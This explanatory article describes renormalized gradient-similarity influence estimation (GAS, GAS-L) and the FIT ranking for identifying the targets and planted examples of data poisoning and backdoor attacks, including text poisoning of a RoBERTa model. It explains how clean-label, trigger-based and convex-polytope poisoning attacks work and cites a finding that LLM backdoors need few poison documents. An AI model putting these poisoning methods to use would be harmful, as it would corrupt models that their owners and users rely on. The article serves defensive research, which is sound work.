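# Renormalized influence estimation (GAS) for finding the target of data poisoning attacks

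## Targeted poisoning attacks and the estimation of training influence

An attacker who adds a few examples to a model's training data can control how the model later treats one particular input. Renormalized influence estimation is a method that helps the model's owner identify that input and the training examples responsible. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) introduced the method at CCS, a leading computer security conference.

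*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants an organization's spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails to change how the filter classifies them. But the filter is trained on mail that people in the organization receive, and anyone can send them mail. By sending the right messages, the retailer can train the filter to treat the competitor's emails as spam. The retailer also has good reason to keep the filter working on other mail, because people would soon notice a filter that fails everywhere.

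### Kinds of attack

A targeted attack changes a model's predictions for one or a few chosen inputs and hardly affects its overall accuracy. An indiscriminate attack, or availability attack, lowers overall accuracy, and that drop reveals the attack.

A single planted image can be enough to make a model misclassify a chosen target. Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image classifier to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 ordinary images and one planted image. To a person, the planted image looked like, for example, a correctly labeled dog, but the network's internal representation of it was close to that of a chosen fish. They repeated this 1,099 times with a different target each time. The model misclassified the target in every run, and its accuracy on all the test images fell by about 0.2% on average. When the network retrained all its layers, the attack needed 50 planted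 images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

The retailer's scheme is a data poisoning attack, in which the attacker alters only the training data and leaves the target unchanged. In a backdoor attack, the planted examples carry a trigger, such as a few brightened pixels or a burst of noise, and the model learns to misclassify any input with that trigger. The attacker must then add the trigger to the target as well, but can reuse it on as many inputs as they like. NIST, the US standards institute, listed availability, targeted and backdoor attacks all under "poisoning" in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy, whereas Hammoudeh and Lowd use the word only for attacks that leave the target unchanged.

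Backdoors in large language models also seem to need few poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and found that the number of malicious documents an attacker needed stayed nearly constant as the data grew.

### Two tasks for the defender

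Hammoudeh and Lowd give the defender two tasks. The first, target identification, is to decide whether a given test input is the target of an attack. They knew of no earlier work on this task beyond very simple settings. The second is to find the adversarial set, the training examples that the attacker planted or altered.

Finding the target and finding the adversarial training examples are related tasks because the attacker can add only a few examples. To change a prediction, those few examples must influence it strongly. An ordinary prediction has many weak influences and very few strong ones, so a target should stand out as an input with unusually many highly influential training examples. Those examples are also the likely adversarial set. This approach depends on the attacker adding few examples and on the defender being able to measure influence well.

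Finding an attack's target, rather than only the bad training data, is useful partly for what Hammoudeh (2023), in *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, calls forensic reasons. An analyst who learns that a mail filter is blocking one particular company's mail has a short list of suspects, and the remedy may lie outside machine learning. Hammoudeh and Lowd mention the precedent of stopping spammers through their payment processors.

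Knowing the target also helps a defender repair the model. Defenders who remove suspicious examples from a training set have never had a good rule for how many to remove. If they remove too few, the attack still works, but removing too many reduces accuracy. A defender who knows the target can remove the examples with exceptional influence on it, retrain, and repeat until the model no longer makes the false prediction. Training examples that look odd but help with other inputs can stay. Certified defences, which carry a mathematical guarantee, change how the model handles every input, and Hammoudeh and Lowd cite cases in which this produced up to ten times as many errors on clean data. Their method offers no comparable guarantee, and they describe the two approaches as complementary.

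### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker and defender each know and can do. Here, the attacker adds a limited number of examples to the training set (the paper's example is 1% of the set) so that the model assigns every target a wrong label chosen by the attacker but otherwise performs as before. The attacker knows any pretrained parameters that training starts from, as well as the training settings and the clean data if the attack requires them.

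The attacker does not know the random seed, the number that determines the order of the training examples and any random starting values in the model. The planted examples therefore have to work on average over many possible training runs.

The defender has the whole training set (including the planted examples), copies of the model saved during training, and a list of inputs to check. Nobody can check every email a filter might receive, so the defender will miss a target that isn't on the list. Unlike some backdoor defences, the method doesn't require data known to be clean. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't use the method, because they have neither the training data nor the saved copies.

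### What influence means

A neural network turns an input into a prediction using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. The loss measures how badly a prediction misses the label. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when the model is confident and wrong. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes their gradients, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. A checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters saved during training.

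The plainest way to measure a training example's influence is to train the model with it and without it, then compare the loss on a test input. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, write this leave-one-out influence as

$$I_{\text{LOO}}(z_i, z_{\text{te}}) = L(z_{\text{te}}; \theta_{-i}) - L(z_{\text{te}}; \theta_T)$$

Here $z_i$ is the training example, $z_{\text{te}}$ is the test input together with a label, and $L$ is the loss. The parameters after $T$ steps of training on all the data are $\theta_T$, and the final parameters when training omits $z_i$ are $\theta_{-i}$. A positive value means that the loss is higher when training omits the example, so the example supported the prediction. When searching for attacks, the defender uses the model's predicted label in $z_{\text{te}}$, without knowing whether it is right. If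 the retailer's attack has succeeded, that label is "spam", and the planted emails should score high.

For $n$ training examples this takes $n+1$ rounds of training, and more in practice, since two runs on the same data can give different models. Unlimited computing would still not solve a second problem, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. When the data contains near copies of an example, deleting one of them may change nothing, even though the copies together decide the prediction. An adversarial set of fifty similar emails is such a case.

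### Estimates from the final model

Influence estimators replace the retraining with calculations on gradients. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics. Instead of deleting an example, suppose its weight in the training loss grows by a tiny amount. Calculus gives the rate at which the best parameters shift in response, and multiplying that shift by the test input's gradient gives the change in the test loss. Deleting one of $n$ examples is the same as changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the estimate of leave-one-out influence is

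$$I_{\text{IF}}(z_i, z_{\text{te}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{te}}; \theta_T)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i; \theta_T)$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient, and $\top$ turns the first gradient on its side so that the product comes out as a single number. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction around $\theta_T$. Its inverse, $H^{-1}$, gives extra weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, where the other examples put up little resistance to a shift. (Koh and Liang's own formula has a minus sign and no $1/n$, because it describes adding weight to an example.)

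The derivation assumes that the loss surface is a single bowl and that training has reached the bottom. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched actual retraining. Deep networks generally break both assumptions. The survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd describes tests in which changes to a network's width, depth, starting values and regularization made the estimates less accurate, and reports that estimating influence for one test input can take several hours. It also cites Bae and colleagues, who argue that influence functions accurately answer a different question: what would removing an example do if the model's predictions also had to stay close to what they were? Their argument gives the mathematics some support, but a defender against poisoning wants to know what produced the original prediction.

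The representer point method (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018, *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*) treats everything before a network's last layer as fixed and splits the prediction into a sum of contributions, one from each training example. It is much faster, but it misses anything that shows up only in earlier layers.

Influence functions and representer points are static estimators, which use only the final model. Dynamic estimators use parameters from throughout training, which takes more storage and usually more computation but needs weaker assumptions.

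### Estimates from the whole of training

TracIn, a dynamic estimator by Garima and colleagues (cited in later papers as Pruthi and colleagues), adds up how much the test input's loss fell at each step in which the model trained on a given example. The score therefore depends on the example's position in the shuffled training order, so two identical copies can receive very different scores.

Their more practical version, TracInCP, removes that accident by scoring every training example at every selected checkpoint. In the notation of Hammoudeh and Lowd,

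$$I_{\text{TracInCP}}(z_i, z_{\text{te}}) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta L(z_i; \theta_{t-1}),\ \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{te}}; \theta_{t-1}) \big\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of selected training steps, $\theta_{t-1}$ the parameters saved just before step $t$, $\eta_t$ the learning rate, and $b$ the number of examples in a batch. The original formula leaves out $b$, which does not change the ranking if the batch size is constant. The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two gradients.

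The dot product appears because a training step on $z_i$ moves the parameters against the gradient of $z_i$, which also lowers the test loss if the test input's gradient points in a similar direction. Suppose a model has two parameters and the training example's gradient is (2, 1). If the test gradient is (3, −1), the dot product is 6 − 1 = 5, so learning the example lowers the test loss. If the test gradient is (−1, −1), the dot product is −3, so learning the example raises the test loss.

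*Simfluence* (2023) notes that these steps are hypothetical, since the model was probably training on another example at that checkpoint, and that the calculation treats the loss as linear over one step. The linear assumption held up well on a small digit classifier, where Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between estimated and actual changes in loss. Relying on a few checkpoints is more worrying, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that it may reduce accuracy.

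Garima and colleagues also tested TracInCP as a detector of bad data. They mislabelled 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with under 50% when using influence functions or representer points. This is weaker evidence that TracInCP can catch attackers, because mislabelled images are outliers that tend to have high losses and large gradients, which produce large dot products. A planted example that the model has already learned well has a small gradient and can rank low however much it matters. Renormalization is meant to remove this bias, called the low-loss penalty.

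### Measuring the quality of a ranking

The defender ranks training examples by influence in one task and test inputs by suspicion in the other. Accuracy is a poor way to grade these rankings. If 50 of 25,000 training examples are planted, a program that labels every example clean is right 99.8% of the time.

Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall as the defender works down the list from the top. Recall is the share of the sought items found so far, and precision is the share of the items checked so far that were sought. AUPRC equals 1 when all the sought items are at the top of the list. In a long list in random order, it is close to the share of sought items, or about 0.002 for 50 in 25,000.

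If two of ten training examples are planted and they rank first and fourth, the defender finds one on the first check, at a precision of 1. The defender finds the other on the fourth check, when two of the four examples checked are planted, so precision is 0.5. Each find adds 0.5 to recall, so the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

With a single target, the sum has only one term. If the target is ranked $r$, precision at that point is $1/r$ and recall rises from zero to one, so AUPRC is $1/r$: 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. The score drops sharply for near misses, even though an analyst with a thousand inputs to check might be satisfied to find the target among the first ten. Dividing one by the mean AUPRC over several runs also doesn't generally give the mean rank. For example, ranks of 1 and 4 give a mean AUPRC of 0.625, which corresponds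 to a rank of 1.6, but the mean rank is 2.5.

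## How GAS scores training examples and how FIT ranks targets

GAS differs from TracInCP only in that the score at each checkpoint depends on the directions of the training and test gradients but not their lengths. FIT then looks for test inputs for which an unusual number of training examples have very high GAS scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd arrived at the change by asking why existing estimators often miss planted examples even when the defender already knows the target.

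### The low-loss penalty

Let $a$ be the model's output for an example, before the model turns it into a probability. The parameters affect the loss only through this output, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta) = \frac{\partial \ell(a,y)}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\ell(a,y)$ is the loss for output $a$ and label $y$. The first factor is the rate at which the loss changes with the output, and the second is the rate at which the output changes with each parameter. When a model already fits an example well, pushing the output further barely lowers the loss, so the first factor and the whole gradient are close to zero.

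With logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes, the first factor has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. At $p = 0.5$ the factor is 0.5. At $p = 0.999$ it is 0.001, which is 500 times smaller.

Every estimator in the previous section multiplies its score by this factor, which causes the low-loss penalty. In TracIn and TracInCP, the factor comes from the training gradient. Influence functions also include it, because multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian does not undo its scale. The representer point method uses $\partial \ell/\partial a$ directly.

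In their Theorem 4.1, Hammoudeh and Lowd make the link between loss and gradient exact for a model with a single output. Suppose the loss is never negative, twice differentiable and strictly convex (its slope always increases from left to right). Suppose also that it is either decreasing or even, meaning symmetric about zero. Then

$$\ell(a) < \ell(a') \;\Rightarrow\; |\ell'(a)| < |\ell'(a')|$$

The example with the lower loss always has the smaller derivative in magnitude. Logistic loss is the decreasing case, where $a$ is positive when the output favors the correct label. Squared error is the even case, where $a$ is the gap between the output and the correct value.

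The proof has two cases. If the loss is decreasing, a lower loss means a larger $a$. Strict convexity makes the slope higher at that larger $a$, and since a decreasing function never has a positive slope, the higher slope is closer to zero. If the loss is even, its minimum is at zero and it decreases to the left of zero. The same argument works there, and symmetry extends it to the right.

With more than two classes, the first factor becomes a vector of derivatives, one per class, and an example with a higher loss can have a shorter vector. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy loss is 0.69 and the vector has length 0.70. If the probabilities for another example are 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, with the first class again correct, the loss is higher, at 0.80, but the length is only 0.67, because the model has spread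 its error more evenly over the two wrong classes.

The theorem also leaves out the second factor, $\partial a/\partial\theta$, which differs between examples, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a short gradient. In the experiment described next, however, the relative lengths of planted and clean gradients closely followed their losses throughout training.

Large gradients move a model more, but Hammoudeh and Lowd object that the estimators measure little else. The estimators therefore favor training examples that affect many predictions, whereas a targeted attack relies on examples that strongly affect a few.

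### Why planted examples have low loss

Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 images of handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified digits almost at random, while those trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane, so the 150 zeros had caused that prediction. But the zeros' median loss was generally several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs, and none of the four standard estimators consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples.

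Each zero had a low loss partly because of the other 149. A training step on one zero also lowers the loss on the rest, so the model soon fits all of them and their gradients become small. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this a group effect. The retailer's planted emails would reinforce one another in the same way. An attacker who can add only a few examples needs them to work together, so these estimators tend to miss the examples in an effective attack.

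Neural networks also tend to learn simple, distinctive features quickly and confidently, and a backdoor trigger is often such a feature. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite work in which models learned planted data faster than clean data, with a sudden drop in loss early in training. An estimator that uses only the final model misses the period before that drop. TracInCP can include that period if the defender saved checkpoints early enough, but those few checkpoints then dominate the score.

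### Renormalization

The dot product of two gradients equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. A high score can therefore come from a long training gradient or from close alignment with the test gradient, as *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) points out in a study of music-generating models. Renormalization keeps only the alignment, by replacing each gradient $g$ with $g/\lVert g\rVert$, a vector of length one in the same direction. Applied to TracInCP, it gives

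$$\text{GAS}(z_i, z_{\text{te}}) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \frac{\big\langle \nabla_\theta L(z_i; \theta_{t-1}),\ \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{te}}; \theta_{t-1}) \big\rangle}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L(z_i; \theta_{t-1})\rVert\ \lVert \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{te}}; \theta_{t-1})\rVert}$$

The large fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. GAS adds up these similarities over the checkpoints, with the same weights as TracInCP.

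A linear model with logistic loss shows the effect at a single checkpoint. In this model, a training example's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by $1-p$, up to a sign that depends on the class and cancels when the training example and the test input have the same label. Suppose the test gradient has length one and points along (1, 0), and ignore the learning rate and batch size.

| Training example | Features | Probability of its label | Gradient | Raw score | Renormalized score |
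|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | (1, 0) | 0.999 | (0.001, 0) | 0.001 | 1 |
| Clean, same class | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The planted example matches the test input's direction exactly, but its raw score is 300 times lower than the clean example's because the model already fits it. After renormalization, the planted example ranks first.

The length of the test gradient doesn't affect the ranking at a single checkpoint, because it multiplies every score equally, but it does when scores are combined across checkpoints. The test gradient tends to be longest early in training and at checkpoints where the model predicts a different label from its final one. At those checkpoints, the model hasn't yet learned whatever leads it to the final label.

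Suppose the test gradient has length 2 at an early checkpoint and 0.01 at a late one, with the same learning rate at both. A clean example's gradient has a cosine similarity with the test gradient of 0.3 at the early checkpoint and 0 at the late one, while a planted example's has 0 and then 0.9. Rescaling only the training gradients gives the clean example a score of 0.6 and the planted one 0.009. Rescaling the test gradients as well gives scores of 0.3 and 0.9.

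Because GAS discards gradient length, it doesn't estimate how much the loss would change if training left an example out. An example that the model would have fitted anyway can get a high score just because its gradient points the right way. GAS is better understood as a measure of how similar an example's gradient is to the target's during training, and experiments are needed to show whether high similarity reveals an attack. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), a study of attribution in reinforcement learning, includes a useful control that ranks examples by gradient length alone, without any target. If that ranking does nearly as well as the targeted one, the targeted score works because of gradient size, not direction.

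### Rescaling each layer separately

A few layers can account for most of a gradient's length. In one image classifier that Hammoudeh and Lowd attacked with backdoors, the first convolutional layer and the final layer held 0.04% of the parameters but made up over half the length of the target's gradient. On average, each parameter in those two layers contributed more than 2,000 times as much as a parameter elsewhere. Ordinary renormalization rescales the whole gradient and preserves this imbalance, so it could miss evidence of an attack in the other layers.

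GAS-L divides each layer's part of the gradient by that part's own length. The score at each checkpoint is then the sum of the layers' separate cosine similarities, which weights every layer equally. This helps if the planted examples resemble the target mainly in a layer with small gradients, but it hurts if some layers carry no useful signal. Either of the two layers in this classifier could dominate, depending on the trigger, so a defender can't easily know in advance whether GAS or GAS-L will work better.

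### RelatIF and other ways to correct the scores

Cosine similarity between gradients is older than GAS. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) credits it to 2019 work by Charpiat and colleagues. Hammoudeh and Lowd's contribution was to diagnose the low-loss penalty, sum the similarities over training and use the results to look for attacks.

Unlike GAS, *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020), an earlier correction to influence functions, was meant to explain a prediction to a user by showing relevant training examples. Influence functions kept returning the same outliers and mislabeled examples. For 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, the most influential training examples came from a pool of only 2,279 images. The model gave these images' labels an average probability of 0.43.

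Barshan and colleagues therefore asked which training example would change the test loss most if the model's parameters could move only a fixed distance. The answer is the example with the largest value, ignoring sign, of

$$\frac{I_{\text{IF}}(z_i, z_{\text{te}})}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta_T)\rVert}$$

The denominator measures how far the parameters would shift if a training example's weight changed. A second version instead divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself, which limits the expected change in the model's losses.

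The examples chosen with this correction were still influential. For each of 100 test images of digits, Barshan and colleagues retrained a classifier without each method's top-ranked training example. Removing the example chosen by influence functions raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average, and removing RelatIF's choice raised it by 0.0084, a difference within the margin of error. But removing RelatIF's choice moved the model's parameters only about a tenth as far. A defender looking for a targeted attack also needs examples like RelatIF's, which had a similar effect on the test image and much less effect on everything else.

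RelatIF divides by the length of the parameter shift, whereas renormalization divides by the length of the gradient. RelatIF also uses only the final model, so it can't correct for changes in the test gradient during training, and it needs a Hessian calculation for every training example. Hammoudeh and Lowd write that, because of this computation, it was tested only on training sets of a few hundred examples. That appears to be an error, since Barshan and colleagues approximated the Hessian and their top-five lists for CIFAR-10 contained over 26,000 different training images.

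A more direct correction would divide by the size of $\partial\ell/\partial a$ alone. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that this beat GAS on the handwritten zeros but did worse on a text-poisoning attack against a large language model, where the second factor, $\partial a/\partial\theta$, varies widely. Dividing by the full gradient length corrects for both factors and is easier to program because standard software returns the full gradient.

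*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) makes almost the same correction for language models. It computes gradients from the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, instead of the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$. The cross-entropy gradient is $1-p$ times the log-odds gradient, so the change removes the penalty separately for each token (a word or piece of a word).

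Renormalizing a whole document can't do that, because dividing the gradient by its length scales every token's contribution equally. Tokens the model predicts poorly still outweigh those it has learned well, including any that state the fact in question. That may be why plain cosine similarity did poorly when Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented functions and searched for the documents that had taught it each one. Cosine similarity found fewer than 35% of the right documents in every such test. In one of the harder versions, switching to log-odds raised the share found by the ordinary dot product from 1% to 35%, and also keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%. Yu and colleagues weren't studying attacks, but their result suggests that GAS could miss a planted document in which only a few words cause the harm.

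### From influence scores to a ranking of targets

So far we have assumed that the target is known. FIT searches for it among the test inputs the defender has chosen to check. For each of these candidates, FIT first computes the GAS or GAS-L score of every training example. With 10,000 training examples, each candidate has a list of 10,000 scores.

The second step puts the lists on a common scale. From each score $v_i$, FIT subtracts the median of the list, then divides by a measure of spread called $Q$:

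$$\sigma_i = \frac{v_i - \text{median}(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The median and $Q$ remain usable until about half the scores are corrupt, whereas a single extreme score can shift the mean or standard deviation by any amount, and planted examples are likely to have extreme scores. $Q$ is found by sorting the absolute differences between every pair of scores and multiplying the one about a quarter of the way up by 2.2219. This constant makes $Q$ match the standard deviation when scores follow a normal distribution. A faster algorithm gives the same answer without listing every pair. If 50 of 10,000 scores come from planted examples, only about 1% of the pairs include one, so $Q$ hardly changes.

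The difference is large when many examples are planted. Suppose the clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples are planted and score about 6. The planted examples inflate the standard deviation so much that their standardized scores fall below 3, whereas standardizing with the median and $Q$ keeps them near 5.

Hammoudeh and Lowd chose $Q$, which Peter Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux proposed in 1993, over the better-known median absolute deviation. $Q$ is more precise on normally distributed data, and it doesn't assume that the scores are symmetric, so it suits a search for outliers on only one side.

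In the third step, FIT takes each candidate's $k$-th largest standardized score as its upper-tail heaviness. The last step ranks the candidates from heaviest to lightest tail.

An ordinary candidate with 10,000 roughly normal scores has a tenth-largest score near 3.1. If 50 planted examples score about 6 on a target, its tenth-largest score is at least about 6, which puts the target at the top of the ranking.

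Using the tenth-largest score instead of the largest guards against isolated high scores. One clean training example might nearly duplicate a test input and score very high. Chance alone would also produce some high scores. Among 1,000 ordinary candidates with independent normal scores, the highest score overall would be about 5.2, but the highest tenth-largest score would be only about 3.4.

However, FIT may miss an attack with fewer than $k$ planted examples, and a defender has to choose $k$ without knowing how many were planted. If the attacker in this illustration needed only eight, the target's tenth largest score would belong to a clean example and would be about 3.6. Hammoudeh and Lowd set $k$ to 10 for three of the attacks they tested and to 2 for the fourth.

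The distribution of real scores depends on the model, the data and the predicted class, so FIT judges candidates against one another rather than against a fixed value. With several classes, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that it generally works better to compute the median and $Q$ from only the training examples that have the candidate's predicted label, and to compare the candidate only with other candidates with the same predicted label.

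FIT's ranking does not show whether an attack took place. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider only successful attacks and set no threshold above which a candidate counts as a target. Some candidate will rank first even if nobody has attacked the model, so the defender needs other evidence. The simplest is a person's judgment of whether the top candidate's predicted label is wrong.

### Repairing the model

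Once the defender has settled on a likely target, the repair loop runs as follows:

1. Compute the standardized GAS scores of all the training examples for the target.
2. Remove every training example whose score is at or above a cutoff.
3. Retrain the model from its original starting point on the remaining data.
4. Stop if the target's predicted label has changed. Otherwise repeat, if necessary with a lower cutoff.

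The loop recomputes the scores each time because retraining on different data can change which examples matter. A high cutoff removes less clean data but may require more rounds. In the illustration with 50 planted examples, a cutoff of 4 would remove all 50 and probably no clean examples. A cutoff of 3 would also remove about 13 clean examples, and a cutoff of 2 more than 200. For the text-poisoning attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd started at 4 and lowered the cutoff by 0.5 after each round. For one image backdoor, they started at 2 and lowered it by 0.25 every four rounds.

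If the defender cares about only one input, a rule that overrides the model's answer for that input would fix the error without retraining or removing any data.

The loop stops only when the target's label changes, so whenever it finishes, the attack on that target has failed. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this success "guaranteed" and tautological. The label would also change eventually if the defender had picked the wrong input, since removing enough of the data behind a correct prediction changes that prediction too. When there are more than two classes, the new label may still be wrong. Testing the repair therefore requires counting how many planted and clean examples the loop removed, measuring the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and checking whether the attack still works on targets that the loop never used.

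## Controlled tests on known attacks

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their method in 2022 with two demonstrations and four published attacks. In the attack tests, they knew which training examples were planted, so they could grade each ranking exactly. They used an image classifier called ResNet9, a small speech network, and RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. These models were typical of the time but are small by today's standards. The code is public, so others can rerun the tests.

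### Two demonstrations

The first demonstration uses the frog and airplane photographs with 150 handwritten zeros added. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 networks from different random starting values and, for each network, used every estimator to rank the training examples by influence on the prediction for a new zero. TracInCP did best of the four standard estimators. After renormalization, all four consistently ranked zeros in the top five, and AUPRC rose by up to 25 times. GAS did best by a wide margin.

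This test is unrealistically easy by design, since a handwritten zero looks nothing like a photograph of a frog. The results are stronger evidence that the standard estimators fail than that GAS would catch a careful attacker.

In the second demonstration, which has no attacker, Hammoudeh and Lowd removed examples with high scores and retrained to check whether those examples matter to a prediction. They pretrained ResNet9 on eight of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the other two. They then picked a test photograph that the network got wrong in 10% to 20% of repeated fine-tunings, so that even a small change in the training data would have a visible effect. After removing the training photographs that an estimator ranked highest, they trained 20 new models on the rest and counted how many got the test photograph wrong. They ran 30 trials for each of five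 pairs of classes.

If a ranking is good, removing its high-scoring examples should make errors more frequent. On average, the renormalized estimators did at least as well as the originals, whatever share of the data was removed. GAS-L did best overall, though GAS slightly overtook it at the largest shares. Every estimator beat random removal except representer points, which did worse. High-scoring examples therefore tend to support the prediction, at least as a group and for photographs the network was already unsure about.

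### The four attacks

Two of the attacks are backdoors. In the speech attack, the trigger is a short burst of white noise at the start of a recording, which makes a network classify a spoken digit as the next one up. The training set has 3,000 clean recordings and 21 to 28 planted ones, or about 1%. The image attack makes ResNet9 classify cars as dogs, or airplanes as birds. Its trigger is one brightened pixel, four brightened pixels, or noise over the whole image, and 150 of the 10,000 training images (1.5%) carry it.

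The third attack poisons the training data of a RoBERTa model that sorts movie reviews into positive and negative. The attacker picks one short review as the target, such as "a delightful coming-of-age story", and plants 50 examples among 67,349 clean ones (0.07%). An algorithm simulates training and swaps words in the planted reviews until they have the desired effect, often leaving them garbled, as in "a wonderful comesowdergo-age tale". Hammoudeh and Lowd tested eight targets, four of them positive.

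Chen Zhu and colleagues introduced the fourth attack in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019). It is a clean-label attack, meaning that the planted images keep their correct labels and look almost unchanged. The attacker alters them so that their internal representations surround the target's. Let $\phi(x)$ be the network's representation of image $x$ just before the last layer. The attacker wants the target $x_t$ to be a weighted average of the planted images $x_1, \dots, x_m$:

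$$\phi(x_t) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\, \phi(x_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j = 1$$

The last layer is a linear classifier, so its score for a weighted average of inputs is the weighted average of their scores. If it labels all the planted images "bird", it also assigns the label "bird" to anything inside the region they enclose, even a dog. The attacker can't know the final network's parameters, so the algorithm arranges the images on several stand-in networks at once. Hammoudeh and Lowd planted 50 images among 25,000 (0.2%) from five classes, and used a ResNet9 pretrained on the other five.

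### Finding the planted examples

Hammoudeh and Lowd first gave each estimator a true target and measured how well it ranked the planted examples. The table gives the AUPRC for each attack, averaged over its digit pairs, triggers, reviews or class pairs.

| Attack | GAS | GAS-L | TracInCP | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Image backdoor | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
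| Text poisoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| Clean-label image poisoning | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The gap was widest for text, where TracInCP's score also varied greatly with the target review, from 0.009 to 0.63. GAS had weak cases too, such as an AUPRC of 0.74 when one bright pixel made the model classify airplanes as birds.

Renormalization also improved influence functions and representer points on all four attacks, usually by a factor of about ten and once by more than 600. The factors could be this large because some of the original scores were almost zero. Still, the gains across different estimators suggest that the low-loss penalty was a shared cause of failure. Gradient length alone would not have revealed the attacks. In the speech data, many clean recordings had longer gradients than any planted one.

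For the clean-label attack, Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested a defense built for it. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing each training image with its nearest neighbors in the network's internal representation. If the image's label isn't the most common one among those neighbors, the defender removes the image. A planted bird image that is close to a dog image in this representation will mostly have dogs as neighbors, provided the defender looks at enough of them. This defense needs no target. Hammoudeh and Lowd turned its yes-or-no output into a score, tried three neighborhood sizes and kept the best, but its average AUPRC was only 0.09.

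Hammoudeh and Lowd also point out that Deep k-NN removed 4.3% of the clean data in its developers' own tests, while GAS's repair loop removed at most 0.03%, and they call this two orders of magnitude better. The two percentages aren't comparable. Peri and colleagues tested Deep k-NN on training sets of about 500 images with five planted, so 4.3% is about 21 images. It caught all 510 planted images over 102 runs. GAS removed about five clean images from a set of 25,000 but left about a third of the planted ones in place.

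Hammoudeh and Lowd fairly reply that Peri and colleagues had an easier setup, because they pretrained their networks on 48,000 clean images from the same ten classes. Deep k-NN works only if the network's representation groups images by class, and a network that has never trained on dogs or birds may not separate them well. That could explain the poor AUPRC. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduced a successor to the clean-label attack, describes other problems with Deep k-NN. Stopping that attack completely meant discarding more than 70 training images, 45 of them clean. The defence also usually failed when the planted images outnumbered the images in the target's true class.

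### Finding the target

In the next tests, FIT had to pick out the targets from a list of inputs. The speech list had 10 targets and 220 other recordings, and the image backdoor list had 35 targets and 250 others. Each poisoning attack had one target, which Hammoudeh and Lowd mixed with 125 other reviews or 450 other photographs.

There was no earlier method to test against, so the baselines for FIT are four simple rankings of the inputs. Two rank inputs by distance to nearby training examples in the network's internal representation, one starting with the farthest and one with the nearest. The other two rank them by the model's loss, one starting with the highest and one with the lowest. The last column below shows the best of the four for each attack.

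| Attack | FIT with GAS | FIT with GAS-L | Best simple ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.21 (loss) |
| Image backdoor | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 (distance) |
| Text poisoning | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.32 (distance) |
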